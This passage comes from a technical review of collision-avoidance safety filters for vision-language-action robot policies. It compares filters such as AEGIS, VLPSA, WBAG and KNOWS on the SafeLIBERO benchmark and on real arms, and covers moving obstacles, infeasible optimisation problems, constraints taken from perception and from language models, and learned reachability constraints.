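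AEGIS places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and uses the signed distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid as its barrier. While this distance is positive, the plane separates the two bodies, so they cannot touch. A badly placed plane would make them seem closer than they are, so AEGIS rotates the plane to keep the distance as large as possible as the gripper moves. The resulting optimization problem has one linear constraint and takes 0.36 ms to solve, less than 2% of the control cycle.

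The accompanying theorem guarantees that the gripper will never collide with the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle, that the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies, and that they start apart. The proof treats time as continuous and the obstacle as stationary. It doesn't cover the forearm, the elbow or any second obstacle.

To test AEGIS, its developers built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. LIBERO tasks rarely have anything in the arm's way, so SafeLIBERO adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of them, four each from the suites named Spatial, Goal, Object and Long. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the path of the movement. Each of these 32 scenarios has 50 randomised episodes, for a total of 1,600.

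The policy was π0.5, the successor to π0, in a version fine-tuned on LIBERO. The researchers ran it once with only the gripper's position under its control and once with its full actions, which also rotate the gripper:

| Actions | Collision avoidance, π0.5 alone | Collision avoidance with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
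| Full | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success rose because collisions often ruined the task. An obstacle that the arm knocked over could hide the target or trap the arm. Task success fell only on the Long suite, which chains several subtasks together, and only with full actions. In that setting, AEGIS lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3% while raising collision avoidance from 16.5% to 59.8%.

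Even with AEGIS, almost a third of the full-action episodes contained a collision. Its developers attribute the collisions to perception errors and to the unguarded parts of the arm. The sampling rate was probably not the main reason, because AEGIS used $\alpha(h) = 10h$ at 20 updates a second, settings that keep the point in the wall example safe.

*VLSA* reports collision avoidance and task success separately, so the safe success rate, the share of episodes that were both safe and successful, is unknown. With full actions, it could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. The paper also reports that AEGIS avoided obstacles that π0.5 alone hit when tested on a real Franka arm, with two tasks at two levels of difficulty, but it gives no counts.

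### Guarding the whole arm and its load

In September 2026, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, presented a filter that guards the whole arm and any object it holds. Instead of fitting a shape to one obstacle, their system builds a three-dimensional map that marks each small cell of the workspace as free or occupied. It then computes a single barrier for everything in the map by solving Poisson's equation:

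$$\nabla^2 h = f \;\text{ in free space}, \qquad h = 0 \;\text{ on every obstacle surface},$$

where $f$ is a negative function that the designer chooses. The solution, called a Poisson safety function, is positive everywhere in free space. The same equation gives the steady temperature in a room with even heating and obstacles that stay at zero degrees.

In a corridor of width $L$ with $f = -2$, the solution at distance $y$ from one wall is $h = y(L-y)$. It is zero at both walls and highest in the middle. The distance to the nearest wall would also be a natural barrier, but its gradient suddenly reverses along the centre of the corridor. The Poisson function is smooth there, so the correction does not jump when the nearest obstacle changes.

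The filter protects the whole arm by covering the arm's surface with sample points and adding one constraint to the quadratic program for each point. Points between the samples could still hit something, so the system enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the samples. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds sample points on the surface of a volume that encloses it. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the held object stays free of collisions, provided it doesn't move within the grip and the enclosing volume overlaps no obstacle at the start. The volume usually does overlap an obstacle at pick-up, because the object is still resting on a surface. In that case, the barrier condition moves the object toward the safe set.

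The map has to be fine enough for clutter and update quickly enough for moving obstacles. On a powerful graphics card, a uniform grid of 1 cm cells over a workspace 2.4 m wide took 262 ms per update, which allows fewer than four updates a second. Wilkinson and colleagues use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, which takes 8.5 ms per update.

They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO and ran AEGIS again for comparison. The margins of error at 95% confidence are at most 2.4 percentage points:

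| | Collision avoidance | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Overall, VLPSA had collisions in a third as many episodes as AEGIS, with about the same safe success rate, but the results differed widely between suites. The share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions was 50.2% with VLPSA and 26.0% with AEGIS in the Long suite, but 53.2% and 76.8% in the Goal suite. VLPSA also completed fewer tasks than π0.5 alone in the Object suite, where the policy often failed to recover after a correction.

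These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *VLSA*, because Wilkinson and colleagues changed the protocol. They gave AEGIS the obstacle's true identity instead of having a vision-language model identify it, which removed one of the sources of error that AEGIS's developers had blamed for its failures. They also ran every controller at 100 updates a second instead of 20, slightly modified the success criteria, and counted collisions differently.

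The simulator computes contact from simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore adopted a new way of counting collisions, which excludes contacts where the visible surfaces stayed apart and includes only those with real penetration and cases where an obstacle moved without a recorded contact. This rule kept 89% of the collisions recorded for the policy alone but only 41% of those recorded for VLPSA, so it improved VLPSA's score the most. They report that the same differences remain statistically clear under the original criterion, which counts a collision when the obstacle has moved by more than 1 mm.

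A month later, *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo et al., 2026) tested another whole-arm filter on the same benchmark. WBAG represents each link of the arm, each obstacle and the held object by a smooth distance function. For each obstacle, it combines the distances to all the guarded bodies into one barrier that is never larger than the smallest of those distances. An episode counted as unsafe if any object the robot did not need to touch for the task moved more than 1 cm. The filter relied on the simulator to identify which objects were part of the task.

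The results below come from four research groups. Each cell gives collision avoidance first and safe success second. The Agarwal (2026) row, from *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, covers only stationary obstacles.

| Evaluation | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | The researchers' own new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA*, full actions | 17.1% / not given | 68.9% / not given | – |
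| Wilkinson and colleagues | 23.1% / 18.3% | 73.0% / 54.4% | 91.2% / 52.1% |
| Agarwal | 16.6% / 15.1% | 69.3% / 49.8% | 73.0% / 51.7% |
| Zhen and colleagues | 21.3% / 19.0% | 70.9% / 51.1% | 97.4% / 59.4% |

Three groups that had no part in AEGIS reproduced its benefit, using different definitions of a collision and different ways of identifying the obstacle. The gain from about 20% to about 70% in this simulator is therefore well established. So far, only their own developers have tested VLPSA and WBAG in this way.

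Safe success improved much less than collision avoidance. With VLPSA, 39% of episodes ended without a collision but with the task unfinished, compared with 19% for AEGIS in the same test. The same shares, calculated from Zhen and colleagues' figures, are 38% for WBAG and 20% for AEGIS. The stricter filters have mostly replaced collisions with unfinished tasks.

Protecting the held object made a clear difference in both studies of whole-arm filters. Without that protection, collision avoidance fell from 91.2% to 76.7% for VLPSA and from 97.4% to 77.5% for WBAG. The value of protecting the arm itself is less certain. When Zhen and colleagues restricted WBAG to the gripper and the held object, collision avoidance fell to 68.4%, but Agarwal found that protecting the wrist and forearm in addition to the gripper added only six percentage points. A difference in benchmarks may partly explain the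 gap. Zhen and colleagues monitored every object outside the task, while Agarwal monitored one designated obstacle and so could have missed arm collisions with other objects.

Wilkinson and colleagues also tried VLPSA on a real Franka arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl without obstacles, then tested it in a cluttered scene. The policy produced chunks 10 times a second, while the map and barrier updated 40 times a second and the filter 150 times. The policy completed the task on its own but hit several objects, whereas with the filter it completed the task without a collision. In a longer trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm placed the banana twice while avoiding both.

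These trials show that the system can run fast enough on a real robot and cope with scenes its policy wasn't trained on. The researchers don't report a collision rate from repeated trials, so the system's reliability is unknown. As support, they provide a plot in which the barrier stays positive throughout, but they compute the barrier from the same map that the filter uses, so an obstacle missing from the map wouldn't appear in the plot either.

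### Moving obstacles

When an obstacle moves, $h$ changes even if the robot stands still. The derivative $\dot h$ then needs a further term, $\partial h/\partial t$, for the change that the obstacle causes. If the wall moves toward the point at speed $v$, the condition becomes

$$u \leq 10d - v .$$

When the wall is 2 cm away and approaching at 0.5 m/s, the point has to retreat at at least 0.3 m/s. A filter that treats the wall as stationary would let the point approach the wall at up to 0.2 m/s.

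AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start of an episode. *Your Model Already Knows* tests what happens when the obstacle then moves. It adds obstacles to SafeLIBERO that travel in a straight line between two points for 1.5 seconds and then stop. They were set to move more slowly than the arm, so a good filter should be able to avoid them. The paper's filter, KNOWS, locates every object again at each control step, while its main competitor kept an obstacle ellipsoid that the simulator had placed correctly at the start. The outdated position removed nearly all the benefit of filtering. Averaged over the four suites, 76% of episodes had a collision without a filter, 71% with the fixed ellipsoid and 27% with KNOWS. Safe success was 21%, 26% and 56%, respectively.

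KNOWS needs 49 ms per step, mostly for the vision that keeps the position current. At 20 updates a second, that barely fits into the 50 ms available. KNOWS also guards only the gripper.

Agarwal's filter tracks the obstacle with less computation and protects more of the arm. It places five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, and fits one to the obstacle at the start. Every fifth control step, it tracks a set of image points on the obstacle and shifts the obstacle's ellipsoid to match, without changing its shape or orientation. One tracking update takes about 3 ms on a laptop processor, and the quadratic program takes about 2 ms.

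The simulated test had six conditions: a stationary obstacle, one circling with a radius of 2.5 cm, one shuttling back and forth over 30 cm, and three moving away over distances from 5 to 30 cm. All the moving obstacles travelled at 5 cm/s. Each condition had 624 episodes, and an episode counted as a collision if the obstacle was more than 1 mm away from where the simulator had commanded it to be. Averaged over the six conditions, the results were:

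| | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| With AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| With Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The reduction in collisions relative to AEGIS was statistically significant, but the difference in safe success was not. Counting only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle lowers the collision rate to 13.2% with the new filter and 53.9% without any filter.

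Further tests used the condition where the obstacle moves 30 cm. Collisions occurred in 30.3% of episodes when the filter used only the obstacle's starting position, and in 22.4% when it tracked the obstacle. Updating the position once a second gave similar results to updating it every step, because the obstacle moved only 5 cm in a second. Even when the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and motion, 18.4% of episodes had a collision, so perception errors cannot explain all the failures.

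Agarwal also tested the filter on a small SO-101 arm. A person carried a bottle or box across its path during four placement tasks, with four episodes per task. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. The difference in contacts has a p-value of about $0.01$ under Fisher's exact test, but the person can't have moved the obstacle the same way each time.

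A person's hand can easily move ten times as fast as the obstacles in Agarwal's simulation. At 1 m/s, it would move 2.5 cm between updates of the VLPSA map, which is one of the faster maps described here. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the map's delay limits the obstacle speeds their filter can handle. Agarwal's constraints also leave out the obstacle's velocity, so the filter reacts only to where the obstacle was at the last update.

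### When no command passes the test

A quadratic program with several constraints may be infeasible, meaning that no command satisfies all of them. This cannot happen if the obstacles are stationary, the robot is inside the safe set and the command is a velocity that the robot follows exactly. Standing still then gives $\dot h = 0$, which satisfies every constraint.

Moving obstacles remove this way out. Suppose a point lies between two walls that both close in at speed $v$, at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$. It has to retreat from both, and with $\alpha(h) = 10h$, a suitable velocity exists only if

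$$10\,(d_1 + d_2) \geq 2v .$$

At 0.5 m/s, the program becomes infeasible once the gap is narrower than 10 cm. A speed limit on the arm can also make it infeasible with a single wall. If the wall is 1 cm away and approaches at 0.5 m/s, the point has to retreat at 0.4 m/s, which an arm limited to 0.3 m/s cannot do.

The program can also become infeasible around stationary obstacles if the robot is suddenly outside the safe set. A new camera image may show that an obstacle is closer than the map indicated. Zhen and colleagues describe another case, where the gripper closes on an object that lies too close to its neighbour. The constraints then apply to the held object too, so a state that was safe a moment earlier violates one of them.

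*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a solution exists and continues to exist. Its main results assume linear dynamics and flat constraint boundaries. An arm with rotating joints in a cluttered room satisfies neither assumption, so the filters for VLAs need a fallback in case no solution exists.

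KNOWS makes an emergency stop. That is sensible near a stationary obstacle, but a stopped arm can still be hit by something that keeps moving. WBAG adds a slack variable $\delta \geq 0$ to its constraints,

$$\dot h \geq -\alpha(h) - \delta ,$$

with a large penalty on $\delta$ in the cost. The relaxed constraints then conflict less easily, but with $\delta > 0$ the robot may leave the safe set. Zhen and colleagues accordingly restrict their guarantee to the exact version of the filter with $\delta = 0$. VLPSA allows slack only in following the policy's path and keeps its safety constraints strict, so its program can still fail. Agarwal's filter executes the nominal action when its program is infeasible, which turns the protection off in some of the most dangerous moments. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, without claiming a guarantee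 for the running system.

### Torque limits and velocity tracking

All these filters compute a safe velocity and leave it to a lower-level controller to produce it. A heavy arm can't change speed at once. In the wall example, a point approaching at 0.5 m/s first meets the limit at a distance of 5 cm. To follow the falling speed limit, it has to decelerate at

$$10 \times 0.5 = 5\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

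If the robot's motors can manage a deceleration of only 2 m/s², it needs 6.25 cm to stop and hits the wall. With a gain of 4 instead of 10, the limit takes effect 12.5 cm from the wall and requires a deceleration of only 2 m/s². A lower gain therefore protects a robot with weaker braking, but it also makes the robot brake earlier near every object.

Small tracking errors do limited harm. With continuous updates, the point overshoots by at most the speed error divided by the gain, much as with ATACOM. Designers who know the size of the error can therefore enlarge the obstacle by that distance.

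Agarwal and Zhen et al. both point to another source of error. The policies they tested command the gripper's motion, but a seven-joint arm can produce the same gripper motion with different elbow motions. Their filters predict the elbow's motion from a simplified model, while the simulator's controller may choose a different one. A whole-arm filter can then calculate that the elbow will clear an obstacle that it actually hits. VLPSA avoids this ambiguity by commanding joint velocities. Its guarantee still requires accurate tracking, and Wilkinson et al. found that contact disturbs the tracking. Once the simulated arm touched the invisible margin around an object, the contact forces could push it into the object itself.

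## Where the constraints come from

A safety layer enforces only the constraints it is given. The proofs for ATACOM and for control barrier functions start from a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and they hold even if that function doesn't match the robot's actual surroundings. Engineers can write the function in advance, compute it from camera images, get it from a language model, or train a network on examples of failure. Models and training data can cover hazards that are hard to specify by hand, but they make the guarantee depend on more components that can be wrong.

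### Limits known in advance

Some constraints need no camera. The manufacturer publishes the range of each joint, and an engineer can measure where the table and the walls are. To keep the arm inside its workspace, Tölle and colleagues apply two inequalities to each of the virtual spheres that cover it. For a sphere with centre $x$ and radius $r$, they require

$$x_{\min} - x + r \leq 0, \qquad x - x_{\max} + r \leq 0$$

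along each axis. A sphere with a radius of 6 cm must therefore keep its centre at least 6 cm above the table. The same bounds can reserve space for cameras that stand beside the robot.

Self-collision constraints stop the arm from hitting itself. They require only the joint angles and a model of the arm's shape. If the model represents the arm as spheres, the distance between the centres of two spheres on different parts of the arm must exceed the sum of their radii. Tölle and colleagues describe these constraints but did not include them among the three types they used with π0.

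Engineers can check these models for errors before the robot moves. Oversized spheres rule out poses that the arm could safely take, gaps between spheres leave parts of the arm unprotected, and fitting a longer gripper makes the model wrong until someone updates it.

A constraint can also describe the right obstacle and still give little protection. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ATACOM on a simulated air hockey arm that takes accelerations as commands. The arm stayed largely safe with a hand-written constraint that made the safe set forward invariant, which left the arm room to brake. With a constraint that did not, it violated the limits about as much as a robot that learned without any constraint.

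### Boxes from camera images

Objects on a table move between runs, so their positions have to come from cameras. Tölle and colleagues start with SAM2, a network that outlines individual objects in images and video. For each object, it produces a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. Depth cameras add the distance $d$ at each pixel $(u,v)$, and a standard formula converts pixel and distance into a point in space:

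$$p = d\,K^{-1}\,(u,\,v,\,1)^{\mathsf T} .$$

The matrix $K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre. The software combines the points from several views and puts the smallest possible box around them.

Small errors in the image become errors in the box. At a distance of 1 m and a focal length of 700 pixels, a mask that cuts off 7 pixels at the edge of a bottle makes the bottle 1 cm too narrow. The cameras may also miss the far side of an object, which makes the box too shallow. Tölle and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the robot approaches from the side the cameras see. A box can also be too large, as when it includes the empty space under a mug's handle.

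For the evaluation with π0, the researchers drew the bounding boxes themselves to make sure they were reliable. The evaluation therefore tests the safety layer with good boxes and does not measure the error rate of automatic ones. The researchers suggest that detectors that find objects from a text description could draw the boxes instead.

### Choosing which objects to avoid

A box marking a strawberry as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking it up. Someone or something has to decide which objects are obstacles, and that depends on the instruction.

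AEGIS, the CBF filter introduced in *VLSA*, uses a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, to make this decision. AEGIS gives the model the instruction and one camera image, and prompts it to name the single most critical obstacle by colour and type, such as "red milk carton". A detector, GroundingDINO, searches the image for that name, and AEGIS keeps only the match with the highest confidence. From the corresponding depth points, AEGIS removes those outside the workspace, then discards the 20% farthest from the centre and keeps only the largest remaining cluster. It fits its obstacle ellipsoid to that cluster.

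The guarantee for AEGIS assumes that each of these steps worked. The AEGIS paper traces most of the remaining collisions to three perception failures. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded against something harmless. In other cases, the system identified the right object but got its position wrong. The cleaning steps could also remove real parts of the obstacle along with the noise. For example, if the depth points are spread evenly along an upright rod 30 cm tall, discarding the 20% farthest from the center cuts 3 cm from each end. The ellipsoid then covers only the middle 24 cm, and the gripper can hit the top of the rod while the barrier function is still positive.

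These collisions happen because the theorem's assumptions are false in those episodes, so they don't contradict it. The guarantee is only as reliable as the perception it depends on. Better object recognition alone would probably not be enough, since AEGIS still had collisions in 27% of episodes when Wilkinson and colleagues told it which object was the obstacle.

### Reading the target from the policy's attention

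*Your Model Already Knows* presented the KNOWS filter in June 2026. While AEGIS treats only one object as an obstacle, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle except the object the policy is reaching for. It identifies that object from the policy's internals.

A VLA divides the camera image into small patches. When the network computes an action, each attention head assigns every patch a weight, which determines how much that patch contributes. KNOWS recorded every head of π0.5 during four simulated episodes and measured how much weight each one put on the relevant object, which was the target while the arm reached for it and the destination while the arm placed the target there. A few heads stood out, and KNOWS uses the best one for all tasks.

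At run time, a segmentation network finds the movable objects. KNOWS adds up the attention on each object over the last few frames and divides it by the object's area in the image:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}} .$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the attention on object $i$ in frame $t$, and $\alpha_{i,t}$ is its visible area. Without dividing by area, a large object could have the highest value just by covering more patches. If the highest value exceeds the second highest by a set margin, KNOWS removes the object with the highest value from the list of obstacles. Otherwise it keeps every object on the list. Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms because the policy has already done most of the computation.

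KNOWS had an advantage in the test with moving obstacles mainly because it updated their positions. The advantage was largest in the Goal suite, where collisions occurred in 30.5% of episodes with KNOWS, 90% without any filter and 90.5% with the competitor's outdated ellipsoid.

The stationary scenes are a better test of the attention method because the competitor's ellipsoid stays correct in them. Averaged over the eight combinations of suite and obstacle placement, 82% of episodes had a collision without a filter, 21% with the correct ellipsoid and 27% with KNOWS. The safe success rates were 16%, 59% and 57%, respectively. Overall, attention and camera tracking thus worked almost as well as perfect knowledge of the obstacle. They did much worse in the Long suite, where the target changes during the episode, with collisions in 43% of episodes compared with 23% for the correct ellipsoid.

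KNOWS has a weakness that an external model does not. If the policy misinterprets the instruction and reaches for a wine glass, its attention is likely to be on the glass. KNOWS would then remove the glass from the list of obstacles as the arm approaches it.

Another result in the same study makes this concern more plausible. In 80 episodes of the Long suite, the researchers recorded attention without using it for control. Attention density on the correct target early in an episode separated later successes from failures with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher density than a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time. The signal that identifies the target therefore tends to be weaker in episodes where the policy fails. The researchers see low attention on the target as a possible early warning of failure.

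### Rules from a language model

Some spaces are unsafe for a robot to move through even though they contain no obstacles. For example, a robot should not carry a cup of water over a laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find constraints like this and a control barrier function (CBF) filter to enforce them.

The system first builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images and assigns each object a label from a fixed list of categories. It then queries GPT-4o about the held object and each object in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o returns three constraints: the cup must not be above the laptop, the robot should be careful near the laptop, and the robot should not rotate the cup.

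Each type of answer changes the filter in a different way:

- For a forbidden spatial relation such as "above", the system copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets. The result is a column of forbidden space above the laptop, which the filter treats like a solid obstacle.
- For "caution", it reduces the function $\alpha$ that limits how fast the barrier may fall. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced $h^2$ with $\tfrac14 h^2$, so the arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast from the same position.
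- For "constrained rotation", it adds a penalty to the cost of the quadratic program:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 + w_{\text{rot}}^{\mathsf T} L_{\text{rot}}(q,u) .$$

The penalty term $L_{\text{rot}}$ grows as the gripper turns away from its orientation at pick-up and as it turns faster. This makes "keep the cup upright" a soft constraint, so a strong enough command can still tilt the cup. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty because a hard constraint would more often leave the optimization problem without a solution. The median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, which the robot may rotate freely.

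The researchers tested GPT-4o against more than 50 constraints they had written. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of those on the list, and only 29% of the constraints it produced were correct. Asking about each pair of objects separately raised these figures to 99% and 60%, but two in five of the model's constraints were still unnecessary. Unnecessary constraints make the robot take detours or give up on tasks it could have done safely. The figures may be optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on their validation data.

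They then tested the filter on a real Franka arm that people controlled remotely. Each of eight combinations of scene and held object had five runs per method. The table shows the average share of time steps that violated any constraint in four of these combinations:

| Scene and held object | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Filter with the language model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
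| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The full filter had no violations in any of its 40 runs. A filter for collisions alone protected the scene when the robot held a sponge but failed to prevent most of the violations when it held a cup of water. However, this test only measured whether the filter enforced the language model's rules. Only the comparison with the handwritten list shows whether those rules were correct.

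Brunke and colleagues also applied the filter to diffusion policies for five transport tasks in a real kitchen. The filter stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In all the scenes, only the robot and the object it held moved. The system also relied on correct labels. If it mistook a laptop for a tray, it would not forbid the column of space above the laptop.

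### Learning to predict a spill

Some failures, such as spills, are easy to recognise in a picture, but it is hard to say which motions lead to them. Even a good rule about cups doesn't describe how water moves. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, works backwards from failures to the states that make them unavoidable.

Let $\ell(s)$ be a margin that is negative once a failure has happened, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function is

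$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\} .$$

The value function $V(s)$ gives the smallest margin the robot will have from state $s$ onward if it always takes the best available action. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure, even if it has not failed yet. For example, a point moving toward a wall at 0.5 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 6.25 cm to stop. At a distance of 5 cm, the current margin $\ell$ is 5 cm, but $V$ is −1.25 cm. The value function thus includes the braking distance, which an engineer would otherwise have to add by hand.

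A filter based on $V$ lets the normal policy act while $V$ is positive and switches to the action with the highest value when $V$ is about to become negative.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to camera images. The method first trains a world model, a network that compresses each image into a vector, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. The training data include successes, random movements and failures. A classifier then learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, and its output replaces $\ell$. Finally, reinforcement learning estimates $V$ from the world model's predictions alone. The robot must cause some spills to train the world model, but it can then learn to avoid them without causing more and without demonstrations of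 recovery.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In the simplest, a simulated car had to steer around a circular obstacle, which let the researchers compare the method with a nearly exact numerical solution. In the second, a simulated arm worked in clutter and could touch, push and tilt objects but not knock them over. In the third, a real Franka arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them.

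Nakamura and colleagues report that the learned safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. In the Skittles task, it corrected a human operator's motions when they would have caused a spill, mostly left a good policy alone and made a weaker one safer. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds that were not in its training data. These are mild changes because they don't affect how the bag spills, so a stiffer plastic bag would be a harder test.

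The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect solution for $V$ would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The limits of those data already affect training. In the car experiment, the researchers started each imagined run from a real image and stopped it after 25 steps, because longer predictions drift into situations missing from the world model's training data.

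### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

A world model can make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. For example, it may predict that the robot can safely yank an unknown container off a shelf, and a filter that searches for the highest-value action will then accept that motion or even select it.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They estimate the world model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, and add it to the state used in the reachability analysis. The filter treats a prediction as a failure if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The robot then avoids known failures, unfamiliar situations and any state that would inevitably lead to either. They tested the filter in simulation and on a Franka arm.

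The filter's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control an error rate. If the held-out data resemble the training data, this can limit the filter's false alarm rate in familiar situations. It cannot guarantee that the filter will recognise every unfamiliar situation, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

### ATACOM with a learned constraint

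Günster and colleagues combine a learned constraint with a known model of the robot. Their method, D-ATACOM, uses ATACOM's control law but replaces the hand-written constraint with one that a reinforcement learner acquires during training. It learns the quantity

$$V_F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \max\big(k(s_t),0\big)\Big],$$

where $k$ is positive whenever the robot violates a limit, and the discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives less weight to violations further in the future. This is the total violation that the researchers expect if the robot starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Unlike the reachability value, which describes the best the robot could do, $V_F^\pi$ describes what its current policy will do.

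D-ATACOM learns a distribution of future violations and constrains the average of its worst part, because the overall average can hide rare but severe violations. In a normal distribution, for instance, the average of the worst tenth is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The method keeps the average of the worst part below a threshold, which it adjusts after each episode according to how many violations occurred.

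Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with other safe reinforcement learning methods on three simulated tasks:

- In a pole-balancing task, it learned faster than the other safe methods and had few violations.
- When a mobile robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm, it did better than all the alternatives in both safety and task performance.
- In air hockey with a three-joint arm, it was safer than the other learned methods but learned more slowly. It came close to the performance of ATACOM with a correct hand-written constraint.

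The robot has to visit unsafe states to learn what is unsafe, which Günster and colleagues say makes training on a real robot difficult. They could not solve the seven-joint version of air hockey. The learned constraint was also inaccurate in the corners of the table, where the policy performed poorly. Because the constraint depends on the policy that generated the data, it may be wrong for a robot foundation model that moves differently. Günster and colleagues did not test the method on a policy trained by imitation.

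### Copying a barrier function into a camera-only filter

A simulator contains the exact position of every object, so a CBF filter works well there. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) uses such a filter as a teacher for a network that receives only camera images. The robots in the study are wheeled and drive to a goal while a person walks nearby, so the results do not directly apply to robot arms.

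The teacher solves a quadratic program using positions from the simulator. The student network receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the nominal command, and learns to output the teacher's corrected command. The teacher is limited to information the student could infer, so that the task stays learnable. For instance, the teacher reacts to the person only if the person appears in at least one of the three images.

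Its estimate of the person's velocity may therefore be out of date. Yoo and colleagues compute how strongly an error in this velocity would affect the barrier $h$, express the result as a standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and use the smaller barrier

$$\tilde h = h - \beta\sigma_h ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. They describe this as a safety margin and do not claim a probabilistic guarantee.

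The simulated tests covered three driving policies in three places, with 100 trials for each combination:

| Filter | Trials without a collision | Trials that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| Teacher | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| Student | 86.1% | 74.0% |

The student performed nearly as well as its teacher without direct access to positions. Removing the velocity margin raised the student's rate of collisions with the person from 10.8% to 15.3%, although it then hit slightly fewer static obstacles and ran out of time less often.

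In 180 trials on a real robot, split evenly between runs with and without the filter, 79% of the runs with the filter had no collision, compared with 43% of those without it. The training data did not include the people who walked in front of the robot, but it did cover the test locations, because the researchers built a photorealistic simulation of each one and trained a separate student for it. They leave transfer to new places for future work.

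The teacher's quadratic program includes the barrier condition as a hard constraint, so any command it returns satisfies that condition. The student is only trained to imitate these commands, so the condition becomes a soft constraint and the student can still return an unsafe command.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Learned constraints bring back the out-of-distribution problem. Joint limits hold in any kitchen, but a spill classifier works only where its training generalizes. The problem already arises in perception, because SAM2, GroundingDINO and the segmentation network in KNOWS are also learned. Even a safety layer whose proof doesn't involve training data can fail because its object detector wasn't trained on glass teapots.

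The problem is probably smaller for the filter than for the policy. Recognising an obstacle or a spill is usually easier than choosing a good motion in every situation, and engineers can test a detector on thousands of labelled images without moving a robot. The filter helps most when it and the policy make different mistakes. It helps less if both were trained on the same demonstrations, or if the filter depends on the policy's attention, because an unfamiliar scene can then cause both to fail at once.

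Uncertainty estimates help only with the uncertainty they measure. The margin in the study by Yoo and colleagues allows for a person who changes speed, and D-ATACOM's distribution allows for outcomes that vary by chance. Neither is designed to detect a new kind of object. The filter by Seo and colleagues handles new objects by keeping the robot away from what it doesn't know. But a robot foundation model is supposed to work in new homes with new objects, so a strict threshold for what counts as unknown could block many useful tasks, while a loose one would let more unknown hazards through.

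Engineers can limit the damage by using learned constraints only where they have nothing better. A robot could keep hand-written limits for its joints and the table, and add a learned constraint for spills. An error in the spill classifier would then leave the other limits intact, as long as some command satisfied every constraint. Günster and colleagues note that D-ATACOM could easily combine known and learned constraints, but they did not test this, and how to resolve conflicts between the two is still an open question.

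## Keeping corrected actions close to what the policy learned

When a safety layer changes an action, it can move the arm somewhere the demonstrations never covered. A correction can therefore start the same drift as one of the policy's own errors.

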